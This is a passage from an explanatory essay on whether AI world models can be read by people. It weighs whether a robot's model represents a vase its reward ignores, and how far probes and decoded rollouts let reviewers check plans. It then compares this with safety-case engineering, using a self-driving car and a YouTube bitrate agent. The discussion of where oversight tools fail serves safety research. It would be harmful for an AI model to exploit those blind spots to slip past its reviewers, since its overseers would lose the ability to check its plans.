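Ruthenis's own account of what a world model has to contain poses the greatest difficulty for the vase example. It draws on a theorem under which the model must keep all information that affects the best decision. A car's AI would learn about heavy clouds, because rain affects driving, but would discard data about planes in the sky. Likewise, the theorem gives no reason for the robot's model to keep information about the vase if the robot's decisions never depend on it.

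A reply to the essay makes this objection in general terms. There are many ways to divide the world into concepts, and training determines which concepts the model leaves out. Someone who wants to find a particular concept therefore has to influence how the AI learns, and can't just look inside any finished model. Ruthenis agrees that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it has a use for, but expects these to include the important targets, such as a concept of doing what people mean.

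Another reply lists three conditions that must hold before people can understand a concept in the model: the concept must be natural, the AI must devote enough capacity to learning it properly, and people must be able to understand it. The concept of a vase easily meets the first and third conditions. A model trained only on value may not meet the second, even if it predicts every value correctly (Proposition 3).

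The argument is stronger for the kind of AI Ruthenis has in mind, which acts in many areas of life at once. In that setting, according to the essay, everything is connected to everything else. A broken vase might upset the owner, who might then switch off the robot, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would have to represent the vase. For a robot that only delivers boxes, such connections are absent or too weak to affect its training.

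Ruthenis is also less confident about rollouts than about concepts. He distinguishes a store of concepts from an engine that simulates particular situations, and most of his reasons for expecting readability apply to the store. A reviewer might therefore find that the robot's model has a clear concept of a vase and still be unable to tell whether the model predicts that the vase will break under the current plan. Ruthenis thinks it should at least be possible to see which concepts are active during a simulation, and probes on a rollout's latent states do this to a limited extent.

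### What a safety case requires

Safety engineers, by contrast, ask what evidence would justify confidence in a system, and good predictions are only part of that evidence. Zou, writing for the University of York, describes safety assurance as an argument built from testing, analysis and monitoring over a system's whole life. That argument has to cover situations where the original assumptions no longer hold.

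Zou's example is a self-driving car that engineers have approved for certain weather and sensor conditions. A world model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. The engineers need to know how safety changes if visibility worsens during a drive, and they may not be able to infer this from a correlation in the training data. The car also has to detect that conditions have changed and work out what this means for safe operation.

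Zou's argument limits how much a decoder could help, though Zou doesn't discuss decoders. World models take the robot's actions as input, but they usually have no comparable input for a dirty lens or a dark room. A decoded rollout could look entirely convincing in a dark room and give no sign that the model had never been tested there.

An engineer who relies on a decoder-free model needs another source of evidence or protection for every hazard the reward doesn't cover, such as a separate simulator or a sensor that stops the robot when something is in its path.

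Zou adds that the perception system, planner, simulator and safety case may each rest on different assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk. This is a particular concern when people check a robot's plans in a separate simulator. The simulator may model the vase as fragile while the robot's planner has no representation of it, and engineers would have to document that difference and test its consequences.

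The YouTube system is a modest example of such a case. Mandhane and colleagues state that they tested it on short 480p clips with bitrate limits between 256 and 768 kilobits per second, and they report how often the agent broke the limit and by how much. An engineer who wanted to use the system at another resolution would know to run new tests. Even so, the system was weak on slideshows, which average scores could hide, and the engineers handled them with a rule outside the model.
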